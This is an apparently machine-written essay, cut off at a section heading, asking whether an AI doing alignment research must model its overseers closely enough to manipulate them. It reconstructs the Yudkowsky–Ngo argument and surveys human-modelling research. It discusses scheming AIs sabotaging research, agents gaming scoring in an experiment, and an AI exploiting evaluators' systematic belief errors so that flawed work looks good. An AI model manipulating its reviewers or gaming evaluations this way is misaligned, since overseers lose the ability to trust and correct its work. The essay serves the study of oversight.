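# Does alignment research require an AI to model its human overseers?

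## Why AI developers want AI to do alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The field is young and has few researchers. Since about 2022, some of them have argued that AI systems should take over much of the work, and as of late 2026, AI systems do parts of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Researchers call alignment research done largely or wholly by AI systems "automated alignment research".

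Alignment research exists because of how developers build modern AI. They train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, by repeating one simple adjustment an immense number of times rather than by writing rules for its behavior. Afterwards they run experiments to find out what the network does. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) compares the study of these networks to neuroscience, since researchers can identify small mechanisms but can't describe the behavior of the whole in terms they fully understand. Pachocki says an aligned system should try to accomplish the goal at hand (goal alignment) and should act on good principles even when its instructions conflict or its situation is unlike anything in its training (value alignment). The difficulty with value alignment is generalization, because good behavior in training is sometimes rather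 weak evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere.

Day-to-day alignment research takes quite different forms. One researcher might look inside a network by feeding a language model several thousand true and false statements, recording the numbers that pass through one of its middle layers for each one, and fitting a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, she has some evidence of how the network represents truth, and she can check whether the model's answers to users match that representation.

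A colleague might be training a reward model, a second network that scores the first one's answers. People compare two answers to the same question, and the colleague adjusts the reward model until it scores the answers they prefer higher. If this works, the reward model can use a limited number of human judgments to score any answer, including ones nobody has read. But training can also go wrong and produce a reward model that favors whatever looks good to a hurried reader.

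Other alignment work is theoretical. Suppose an auditor inspects each of an AI's actions independently with probability *p*. The chance that the auditor inspects none of *k* bad actions is then (1 − *p*)^*k*, so an auditor who inspects one action in twenty will inspect at least one of sixty bad actions about 95 percent of the time. Published theorems are harder than this, but in many of them a guarantee also follows from stated assumptions about an algorithm. This calculation gives only the chance that the auditor inspects a bad action, not the chance that he recognizes it as bad.

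### How developers make a language model, and who oversees it

Developers want to use language models for this work, and making one takes two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict a very large body of text. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's numbers so that the piece that does come next in the passage would have received a higher probability. This process repeats across the whole body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing but is a poor assistant. For example, it may follow a question with four more questions, because a page of exam questions would continue that way.

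In the second stage, developers train the base model with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions or carries out tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For early AI assistants, the scores came largely from human ratings, by way of a reward model like the one above. For programming tasks, they can come from tests that the program passes or fails. For conduct more generally, Pachocki reports that another AI usually does the grading by comparing the model's actions with a written statement of how it should behave, which companies call a "spec" or a "constitution". He thinks this method works very well in the average case but can be brittle outside it, because it depends on how many kinds of situation the training covered.

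An overseer is a person who checks, rates, corrects or approves an AI system's work. Pretraining has hardly any overseers. Engineers choose and filter the text and monitor the run, but nobody reads each prediction. In feedback training, the overseers are at first the people who compare answers. As AI graders take over that job, the overseers become the people who write the constitution, set up the grader and check its verdicts. An AI grader is not an overseer under this definition, though it stands in for one.

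Oversight continues after training, when staff test a model before release and users correct it. When a model does research, its overseers are the researchers who read its code and results and decide what to believe. In alignment research, these people specialize in the failures they are looking for, which should make them harder to fool than most.

### Too few people and not much time

The simplest reason for wanting AI to do alignment research is a shortage of researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues write that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and that human researchers are the bottleneck on progress. AI researchers are also cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair faults in other models, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and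 Jan Hendrik Kirchner put the cost of one AI researcher at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. A company can also add an AI researcher the same day by starting another copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train.

A shortage of people matters more because AI is advancing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) roughly measures the pace by the length of the software tasks that a model can reliably complete, counted in the time a person would need. In March 2024, the company's best model could reliably complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was twelve hours. The time this length takes to double fell from seven months to about four. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* similarly reports that the best score on an index of general capability grew almost twice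 as fast over two years as over the two years before.

Part of this speed comes from AI systems working on AI, which makes automating alignment research more urgent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In the first, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the second, better AI improves people's ability to handle AI safely. If fast AI labor drives the first loop while the second depends on scarce human experts, the experts will run out of time unless the problem turns out to be small or developers hold back. Carlsmith would like developers to hold back, but he doubts they will do so for long enough.

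The need to keep pace with capabilities research is a good argument for automating alignment research if capabilities research is going to be automated anyway. It is a much weaker argument for automating both, since speeding up both equally would not narrow the gap between them.

### Leike's proposal and Carlsmith's restatement

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known early proposal for having AI do alignment research. He proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to be useful. This would be an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. People would not have to solve the whole problem in advance, because the first such system would help with the rest.

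Leike thought this was feasible for several reasons. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It could work without free access to the internet or the physical world, which would limit the harm it could cause. It would not need to be fully aligned, as long as it sometimes offered helpful ideas. But his argument depends mostly on the claim that people often find it easier to judge an idea than to come up with one. He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment proposal was promising than to come up with a good one himself. If that holds in general, researchers could use a model to generate a hundred or even a million ideas and keep the best.

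In practice, people choosing among a million ideas pick the one that looks best to them, and the more ideas there are, the more likely it is that one looks much better than it is. Leike recognized that the plan depended on human judgment. He answered that if people cannot recognize a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they will not be able to adopt a good proposal from a human either. This is true, and it means weak evaluation is a problem whoever writes the proposals, but it does not show that the problem is equally large when they come from a machine that can produce millions of them and may have learned what its readers like.

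He also warned that automating alignment research might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Most of the hours in experimental alignment research are spent on the same activities as in other machine learning research, so a system that could do one could probably do the other. He expected machine learning research to be automated anyway.

OpenAI adopted the plan the following year, when it announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. According to the introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team would first build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, then use it on the rest of the problem. Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he works toward the same goal.

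Carlsmith took up the idea in 2025 and kept Leike's short name for such a system, an "alignment MVP", but set a higher standard for it. His alignment MVP safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. In one, people do all the research themselves. In the other, they first build an alignment MVP. He argues that building the MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence themselves could also build the MVP, and would then have its help. People might also be able to build the MVP when they could not build an aligned superintelligence unaided, so the MVP route may be available even when the humans-only route is not.

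This establishes that one route is at least as open as the other, but not how likely either is to succeed. Carlsmith spends most of his essay on ways to fail. Developers might run short of time, data or computing power. The AI might be scheming, meaning that it deliberately works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Such an AI might sabotage its research, withhold its best work or manipulate the people around it. Even without any ill will, people might be unable to tell good research from bad.

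In discussing this last danger, he distinguishes kinds of research by how people check them. They check some work just by seeing whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they check experiments and mathematics by well-established methods. They must evaluate conceptual research by thinking about it, which has often failed to produce agreement. He thinks much of alignment research is normal science, and he is fairly hopeful about automating that part first and then using it to help with the conceptual part.

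Humans can still oversee the research done by an alignment MVP. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point when humans no longer play any meaningful role in making sure that the research is safe and its results are sound. Before then, people might let an automated project run and step in only when they notice a problem. They remain its overseers, and its safety may still depend on what they notice.

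### Where automated alignment research stands in late 2026

Neither company claims to have an alignment MVP. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI has reached an earlier target, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it expects could also work on safety and alignment. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labor for every workday of their own, but more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully in the preceding months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

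Similarly, Anthropic says that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. It says Claude could also match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Ian Carlos Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget, 2026). In November METR, an AI evaluation organization, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That estimate is hard to check, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with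 a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were also quite uncertain how to interpret it.

These figures describe AI research in general. Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved*, which looks back on 2025 at Anthropic, gives the best account of alignment research in particular. Over that year, he writes, Claude came to write almost all of the research code, run standard experiments mostly without help, and do most of the work of reading transcripts for misbehavior. It also passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team gives to job candidates. Work without a clear measure of success, which Leike calls "fuzzy", was harder to automate. His colleagues spent a good part of 2025 on methods for supervising hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He still thinks automation can go a long way, because researchers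 have found ways to score several areas of alignment work and spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions of taste.

The experiments of 2026 mostly support his view. AI agents beat human baselines on some scored problems, and Chen and colleagues conclude that automating research on well-characterized failures may be practical in the near term. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a report on an earlier experiment of this sort, warns against taking such success as a sign that models are now general-purpose alignment scientists. The experimenters had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and some of the agents still tried to game the scoring. Newer models still fall short in ordinary work. *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch AI gave six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its staff's work, and none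 met the standard it sets for employees.

People therefore still choose the problems and judge the results, and Anthropic suggests that judging results, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. An automated researcher has to produce work that these people can follow and will accept, which presumably requires knowing something about them. In a 2021 exchange, one researcher went much further, arguing that an AI able to do good alignment research would understand people well enough to manipulate them. If that is right, using AI for alignment research exposes the overseers to manipulation by the system they are checking.

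## The argument and its premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument. He is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on alignment long before the large AI companies were. He thinks alignment is extremely hard. In September 2021 he discussed it on the chat service Discord with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful. Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, moderated.

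### What Ngo and Yudkowsky said

Ngo agreed that people would struggle to align arbitrarily capable AIs, but he saw reason for hope because he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment work by then.

Yudkowsky replied by describing the conditions under which he expected this work to happen. He expected that once somebody builds an AGI, an AI with abilities as general as a person's, there would be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups had one. In that time, one of them would have to use its AGI to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. He calls such a feat a "pivotal act", and he wants the least dangerous one that would work. His stock example is an AI that designs microscopic self-replicating machines to melt the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He doesn't propose doing this, but uses it to show roughly how much power he thinks a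 pivotal act takes.

Ngo suggested another candidate pivotal act, which was to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky thought an AI that could do this would already need extreme levels of alignment, so it would make more sense to do some other pivotal act first. If humanity survived at all, he hoped it would be by using a superintelligence only for "engineering nanosystems", which he called lethally dangerous but still less dangerous than the alternative. He thought that having an AI solve alignment meant having it write AI code and "model human psychology in tremendous detail".

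Ngo asked what made these activities so dangerous, and whether it was the difficulty of overseeing them. They seemed safer to him in one way, because they were closer to "solving intellectual problems" than to "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever people call the task. He said an intellectual problem is dangerous when it requires a powerful mind to think about a domain that, once solved, makes harmful strategies easy to find. He guessed that the first alignment method to work in real life would be 98 percent keeping the AI from thinking about such domains unnecessarily. The other 2 percent would be having it think about a dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone.

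By this criterion, the danger of a problem depends on what else the AI can easily do once it has solved it. A theorem about knots makes hardly any harmful plan easy to carry out. But an AI that has worked out which arguments a reviewer accepts, whether or not they are sound, needs no further research to get bad work past that reviewer. Nanosystems also do badly on this criterion, as Yudkowsky admits, and he didn't explain to Ngo why psychology is worse or why alignment should require so much of it. One plausible reason for ranking psychology as worse is that an AI with a harmful design still has to get it past the people who decide whether to build it, and knowledge of psychology would help it do that.

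Later that day, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why he considered scientific problems so much more problematic than proving theorems, which he would gladly have settled for if theorems alone could save the world. Ngo guessed that it was because people have to understand and judge a scientific solution, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky said that was one factor, along with the fact that scientists invent hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them.

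In a second conversation three days later, Ngo asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99 percent of its time on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that spends even 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He also doubted that an AI's thinking would divide neatly into the part people like and the part they don't. When Ngo mentioned using AI to produce arguments compelling enough to make world leaders slow AI development, Yudkowsky equated this with superhuman manipulation, which he called "just about the worst domain to try to align".

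Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarize the discussion by claiming to state his main idea, because he had tailored his replies to Ngo's questions. An AI modeling human psychology was one of several dangers he raised, and he first mentioned it in half a sentence. It would be a mistake to treat it as the basis of his pessimism.

### Yudkowsky's comment to Cotra

Yudkowsky had made a related point that March, in comments on a draft essay by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted researchers to practice on models that already had more knowledge of some narrow area than the people training them. For example, they might try to get the language model GPT-3 to give the best health advice it could, using feedback from people with less medical knowledge than the model. She wrote that people would probably eventually want ways to supervise, or justifiably trust,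 models more capable than nearly all humans in nearly all domains.

Yudkowsky commented that people should want an AGI that is superhuman at engineering and below human level at "human-modeling-and-manipulation", if such a thing is possible. Cotra called this a fair point and added a footnote. She wrote that if developers could build such a system and use it to reduce the danger from other AI projects, they would not have to work out how to supervise arbitrarily capable models, and that this "could be really good". She did not change her proposal.

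Neither of them suggested that this engineer would do alignment research. Its appeal was that it might make the world safer without doing any. Yudkowsky's hyphenated phrase also combines modeling people with manipulating them. These are separate abilities, and an argument that connects them has to give a reason.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody in these exchanges set out the argument step by step. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

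1. Alignment problems concern human values, judgment and psychology.
2. Solving them well takes a deep model of the overseers.
3. Such a model brings the capacity to manipulate the overseers.
4. That capacity is dangerous in an AI whose aims nobody has yet assured.

If all four premises are true, any AI good enough to solve alignment problems is a danger to the people who want to use it to solve them.

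The first premise is true of some alignment problems. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a position paper from 2019, gives an example from work on learning what people want. Asking someone which of two options they prefer may produce less accurate answers than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. Settling this requires experiments on people, which involve the psychology of rationality, emotion and bias. But other alignment problems, such as calculating how often an auditor inspects a bad action, involve no psychology. So the premise has to be restricted to particular problems, and the interesting version is that it holds for the ones that matter most.

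The second premise is about particular people rather than people in general. It requires an overseer model, which is specific enough to predict how the AI's own overseers will judge its work, including where they will err. Someone could know everything in the textbooks about human bias without knowing which pages a certain reviewer skims, so the first premise doesn't establish the second on its own.

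The third premise links predicting overseers to manipulating them, which means influencing them in ways that bypass or exploit their reasoning. Knowing where a reviewer errs seems to be a large part of being able to exploit the error. The AI would also have to produce work that triggers the error and get the reviewer to read it, but an AI that does research already has readers. Yudkowsky's analogy for dangerous abilities in general was that an AI good at driving red cars will be able to drive blue ones.

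The fourth premise depends on the difference between an AI's capacity (what it could do if it aimed to) and its disposition (what it tends to do). The capacity to manipulate does no harm in an AI that would never use it, but people want alignment research largely because they can't yet be sure of an AI's disposition. Yudkowsky made this point to Ngo when he called having an AI build an aligned AI "full-blown chicken-and-egg", because the first AI would already have to be fully aligned. Manipulation also undermines the usual safeguard, which is that overseers can refuse a dangerous design if they recognize it. An AI that can manipulate them has some influence over whether they recognize it.

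The conclusion has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, an AI cannot do good alignment research without being able to manipulate its overseers. In the weak form, an AI that does good alignment research without this ability may be possible, but all the practical ways to build a good alignment researcher produce one that has it. A single system that did excellent alignment research while knowing almost nothing about people would refute the strong form, but it would refute the weak form only if developers could realistically build it in time.

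Yudkowsky's remarks fit the weak form much better. He told Ngo that his view of intelligence rules out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could build all sorts of strange minds safely. His worry was about what today's methods produce by default. He asked whether someone could make an AI that was good only at designing nanosystems and not also superhuman at understanding and manipulating people, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". Since designing nanosystems would seem to require less psychology than alignment, he was presumably no more hopeful about an AI alignment researcher.

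### Three routes to an overseer model

An AI could come to model its overseers in three ways, and people who defend the second premise don't always say which one they mean.

One route is that an AI learns about people from the subject matter, because alignment is partly about people. In a later interview, which Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky lists what an AI would have to understand to solve alignment, including AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security and the ways AI systems fail. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that could lead an AI doing this research to such questions. Researchers can't measure a very advanced AI's alignment directly, because they can't safely put it where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study stand-ins such as honesty, and choosing a good stand-in requires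 some view of what people care about. Of the three routes, only this one is specific to alignment, and only this one could support the strong form. However, it leads most naturally to knowledge of people in general, rather than of the AI's overseers in particular.

Another route is human feedback. If people judge an AI's research and training rewards whatever they approve, the AI may learn what they approve. Trying to predict Yudkowsky's view, Ngo said that feedback on an AI's plans can't ensure that it learns to make really good plans instead of plans that get really good feedback. The same problem would affect an AI that wrote chemistry reports for human graders, but it may be especially bad in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They conclude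 that automated research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if the AI isn't scheming.

The flaws are systematic, which matters a great deal to the argument about manipulation. An AI would gain little from studying reviewers who made mistakes at random, but if their mistakes follow a pattern, training that rewards approval can also reward learning that pattern. Feedback therefore leads more directly than the other routes to a full model of the overseers, including their errors.

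The remaining route is pretraining on text that people wrote. In the interview that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that large language models are very good at human psychology because predicting what someone will do next "is their entire deal". In November 2021, he described a similar scenario to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. In it, an AI trained on video games and other tasks has also read hundreds of terabytes of web pages and picked up implicit knowledge of "the Things That Generate Text", meaning humans. It comes to understand that some of its problems involve humans and starts making plans to influence them.

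Pretraining happens before anyone gives the model a research task, so this route is not specific to alignment research. If it works as Yudkowsky says, a chemistry assistant made from the same base model would know just as much about people, and keeping AI away from alignment research would not remove that knowledge. Pretraining would mostly teach a model about people in general, but it may also teach it about alignment researchers in particular, since many of them argue at length in public about what convinces them.

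Feedback and pretraining suggest that an AI built by current methods will have a model of its overseers, whether or not the research requires one, so they don't support the second premise as written. This is enough for the weak form, but it doesn't support the strong form.

### Which premises the opponents deny

Shah disagrees with the second premise. When Yudkowsky pressed him for concrete examples of safe AI help with alignment, Shah described an assistant that inspects a neural network, experiments on it and gives its parts names that people can understand. Another might rewrite the network as readable code, and a third might search for inputs that make a model behave badly. He thought such systems could know a lot about connecting a network's activity to human concepts without being very general.

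Yudkowsky replied that methods like these had always been the plan and that he didn't expect them to be enough. He did not claim that these assistants would manipulate anyone. Better tools for seeing inside an AI might give people stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, but they would still have no way to make it stop. So the two disagreed less about what the assistants would know than about whether their work would be good enough. This is a weak point in the argument as people often state it, because if "good alignment research" means only research that solves the whole problem, no existing example can count against the second premise, but the conclusion no longer applies to most of what alignment researchers do.

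Ngo objects to the third and fourth premises. He thought that abilities which go together in humans need not go together in AI. Evolution did very little to fit human brains for science and a great deal to fit them for gaining power over other people, whereas developers can train a network mainly on science. An AI that had only ever answered questions might understand the world very well but lack the abilities needed to pursue goals in it. It might lose track of what it was doing after a week. OpenAI's agents now finish longer tasks, so it isn't safe to rely on that particular weakness, but Ngo could still be right that an AI can have some of these abilities without the others.

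Carlsmith concedes much of the first premise, agreeing that alignment research takes an AI into more dangerous topics than narrower sciences do. He thinks the added risk is worth taking because pretraining exposes models to those topics anyway. He places more hope in the AI's aims, which is where the fourth premise applies. He finds it plausible that the first AIs able to match top experts at research won't be scheming, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models. He also points out that alignment research may have a long-term goal as a field, but each AI working on it could be carrying out a limited task with a short-term target. Yudkowsky is much less optimistic. In a remark Carlsmith quotes, he doubts that anyone could train an actress to simulate him successfully without her becoming dangerous, because he thinks a mind capable of that would start reflecting on itself.

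### The broader claim about capability

This argument is easy to confuse with the broader claim that any AI able to solve alignment would be too capable to trust, whatever it knew about people. Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment and that nobody should trust a smarter one before solving it. In October 2025 Joe Rogero similarly argued that an AI smart enough to solve alignment would probably be smart enough to wonder why it should, and he doubted that developers could build one capable enough to do the research but too weak to rebel successfully. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that Rogero was assuming the AI's goals would be misaligned. Greenblatt thinks AIs just capable enough to take over safety research are reasonably likely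 not to scheme by default, and that further work, some of it by weaker AIs, could improve the odds. His plan is to make AIs that are capable of rebelling trustworthy enough to take over the research, which he expects to be much easier than aligning a vastly superhuman AI directly. He did not claim that AIs too weak to rebel could do all of the research.

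## What it means to model a human mind

The second premise of the argument is that good alignment research requires a deep model of the overseers, but it doesn't define "deep". A human model, broadly defined, is any part of an AI system that carries information about how people think, judge or behave. A chess program that learned only by playing against itself has almost no human model, because no human player influenced its games. A program that learned from people's games has one, even if nobody intended it to. But that model may be shallow, containing nothing about people except which openings are popular.

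### From statistics to simulated people

Chess is a useful example because researchers have modeled its players at several depths. The shallowest models hold only statistics about a population. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) divides players on the website Lichess into seven groups by skill and records which moves tend to follow short sequences of earlier moves in each group. From the first eight moves on each side, its program identifies the right skill level up to 31.7 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for guessing among seven equally common groups. The program does not model why players make their moves. The equivalent for oversight would be a table of how often reviewers approve each kind of report.

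A deeper model predicts what a typical person will do in a situation that nobody has recorded. Maia, the chess program in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but its developers trained it to predict the move a person would play rather than the best move. They made a version for each of nine skill levels, and each version was most accurate for players near its level.

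Marcel Binz and colleagues did something similar for psychology in *Centaur* (2024) by further training a language model on people's choices in many experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), the model matches human behavior better than existing cognitive models, even on tasks outside its training data. Binz and colleagues admit that they neglected data on individual differences, so Centaur is a model of people in general.

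Theory of mind is the ability to work out others' beliefs, wants and intentions and to predict their behavior from them. Maia and Centaur don't need it, because neither has to represent what a person believes or wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained this kind of prediction with the example of a chess computer. Someone could predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from how its program works (the design stance). Against a good program, it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, believes what it ought to believe about the position, and will act rationally. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he thinks it is justified because it predicts well. On this view, an AI could take the intentional stance toward people without anything resembling empathy.

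The intentional stance works badly for blunders, however, because it predicts what a rational player would do. Dennett reserves the physical stance for breakdowns, because even the design stance assumes that the system works as designed. An AI that knows what a reviewer wants, and assumes that she reasons well, will predict her sound judgments better than her mistakes. Mistakes that come from false beliefs are an exception. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it was holding the ball and gave it a good rating, which anyone who knew of that belief could have predicted.

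Other researchers model one particular person. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) further trained Maia on thousands of games by a single player. This raised its accuracy on that player's moves by more than four percentage points on average. Given 100 games by an unknown player, their models could pick the right person out of 400 98 percent of the time.

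Such a model is easy to overrate, though. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a "digital twin" as a model built from one person's real responses that has to answer new questions as that person would. In one study it cites, twins based on interviews scored 0.83 on a social survey, but twins based only on demographic facts scored 0.74. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that a low average error doesn't show that a twin models the individual, since many predictions stay close to the population average. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was about as weak as the one between height and intelligence. None of these people were overseers, but an AI that predicted a reviewer's verdicts from her job title could likewise seem to model her as an individual.

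A person's mistakes are even harder to model. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version of Maia, reports that the program predicts people's worse moves less accurately than their good ones. People try to avoid mistakes, so the ones they make are partly random. But they are not completely random, since the personalized models of McIlroy-Young and colleagues predicted even serious blunders better than the general model did, and could identify players from their mistakes alone.

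The most detailed model of a person would be a simulation that reproduces their thinking. The closest research is on whole brain emulation, which would involve scanning a brain and running a working copy on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for it in 2008. Such a simulation might itself be a mind that can suffer, and Bostrom calls the improper treatment of such minds "mind crime". *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay based on the ideas of the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, gives this as one reason to avoid modeling people, since a model of a person may share whatever makes people matter morally. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* suggests allowing an AI only those models of people that are clearly not sapient, which would require a reliable test for whether a computation is a person. This worry is about harm to the simulated people rather than the overseers, so the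 argument about manipulation doesn't depend on it. An AI could presumably predict whether a reviewer will approve a report with a much less detailed model of her.

### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit human model is a part of a system that its designers built to represent people. An implicit one is information about people that a system learned in training, without its designers building a part to hold it. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared several designs for a robot car that shares a simulated road with a human driver. To do well, the car had to merge in front of the driver and get him to make room. One design assumed the driver had certain goals, such as making progress and avoiding a collision, and estimated from his driving how much each mattered to him. Another used a network trained to predict his movements without assuming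 anything about his goals. Both are explicit models, but only the first uses theory of mind, and it needed the least data when its assumptions were correct.

Swamy and colleagues also tried a design with no model of the driver, in which the car learned what to do by trial and error. If this kind of training succeeds, the car will merge where drivers tend to give way, so it will carry information about drivers even though no part of it was designed to predict them. Philosophers have debated a similar distinction in people. Some hold that we understand others by applying a theory of how minds work, and others that we imagine ourselves in their place and notice what we would decide. Someone who imagines herself in her friends' place may be good at predicting them without being able to state any rules about them.

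A language model's knowledge of people is mostly implicit, so researchers have to look for it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a "user model" as the inferences a language model makes about the user during a conversation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for a user model in the chatbot LLaMa2Chat. They generated thousands of conversations with invented users and trained probes, simple classifiers like the one for true and false statements, to read each user's age, gender, education and social status from the chatbot's internal activity. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on new conversations.

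These scores may be weaker evidence than they seem. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows how well the input alone predicts the same thing, which he calls the floor. He rechecked four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that some of their claims hold up while the text alone largely explains others. A user who mentions her grandchildren has nearly stated her age group, and a probe can find that information in the network even if the chatbot has inferred nothing. The chatbot may still have a user model, but a high probe score alone can't establish that it does.

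Chen and colleagues found better evidence in another experiment, in which altering the internal activity changed the chatbot's answers. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

### Knowing people's values and knowing an overseer

*Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people would want on reflection from how they evaluate things, such as by approving whatever looks good in the time they have. An AI that designs a city's transit system needs to know that passengers dislike waiting, but not that the official who approves the designs never checks the passenger forecasts.

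Lang and Forré's mathematics makes this distinction exact. They describe an AI's behavior by a list of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". For each feature *i*, λᵢ is how far the feature is really present, εᵢ is how far the evaluator believes it is present, and *R*ᵢ is how much she likes it. The behavior's true value to her is the sum of λᵢ*R*ᵢ, but her rating is the sum of εᵢ*R*ᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives her error:

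rating − true value = Σ (εᵢ − λᵢ)*R*ᵢ

For the robot hand, λ is 0 and ε is 1, so the evaluator gives full credit for a grasp that never happened. Knowing human values means knowing *R*, and an AI could learn much of it from novels and moral philosophy. But an AI can't tell from *R* alone where ε departs from λ, because that depends on the evaluator and what she can see, including the angle of the camera. Lang and Forré want to use knowledge of ε to interpret ratings correctly, by attributing them to the behavior the evaluator thought she saw, but an AI could use the same knowledge to find more behavior that only looks good.

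### Shah's scale and Garrabrant's measure

In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah objected to treating human modeling as something a system either does or doesn't do. He thought this led people to say too many wrong things, and he proposed a scale from 0 to 10 instead. His main claim was that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. By the end, he had accepted that feedback on how a system reaches its results, not just on the results, would also add information about people.

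The scale is better than a yes-or-no question, but a single number can't show whom the information is about. A program that writes advertisements for teenagers would score high and might still be useless for predicting an alignment researcher.

Garrabrant thought about the amount of modeling in terms of mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. He imagined an AI as a box that developers can partly see into, and asked whether its contents have mutual information with what humans do. He later said he hadn't meant this as the actual test. Mutual information is generally intractable to compute for a system like this, and it depends on a choice of probability distribution. He suspected the right concept had yet to be invented. Mutual information is still useful for stating what the argument needs, because one can calculate it exactly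 in a simple case.

The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a verdict that is "approve" with probability *p* and "reject" otherwise, Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, gives the formula

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty about a verdict *Y*, written H(*Y*), is 1 bit when the two possible verdicts are equally likely and 0 when the verdict is certain. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) defines the mutual information between *X* and *Y* as I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*X*), where H(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after learning *X*. If *X* is irrelevant to *Y*, learning *X* does not reduce the uncertainty about *Y*, so the mutual information is zero.

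### An overseer who is right 90 percent of the time

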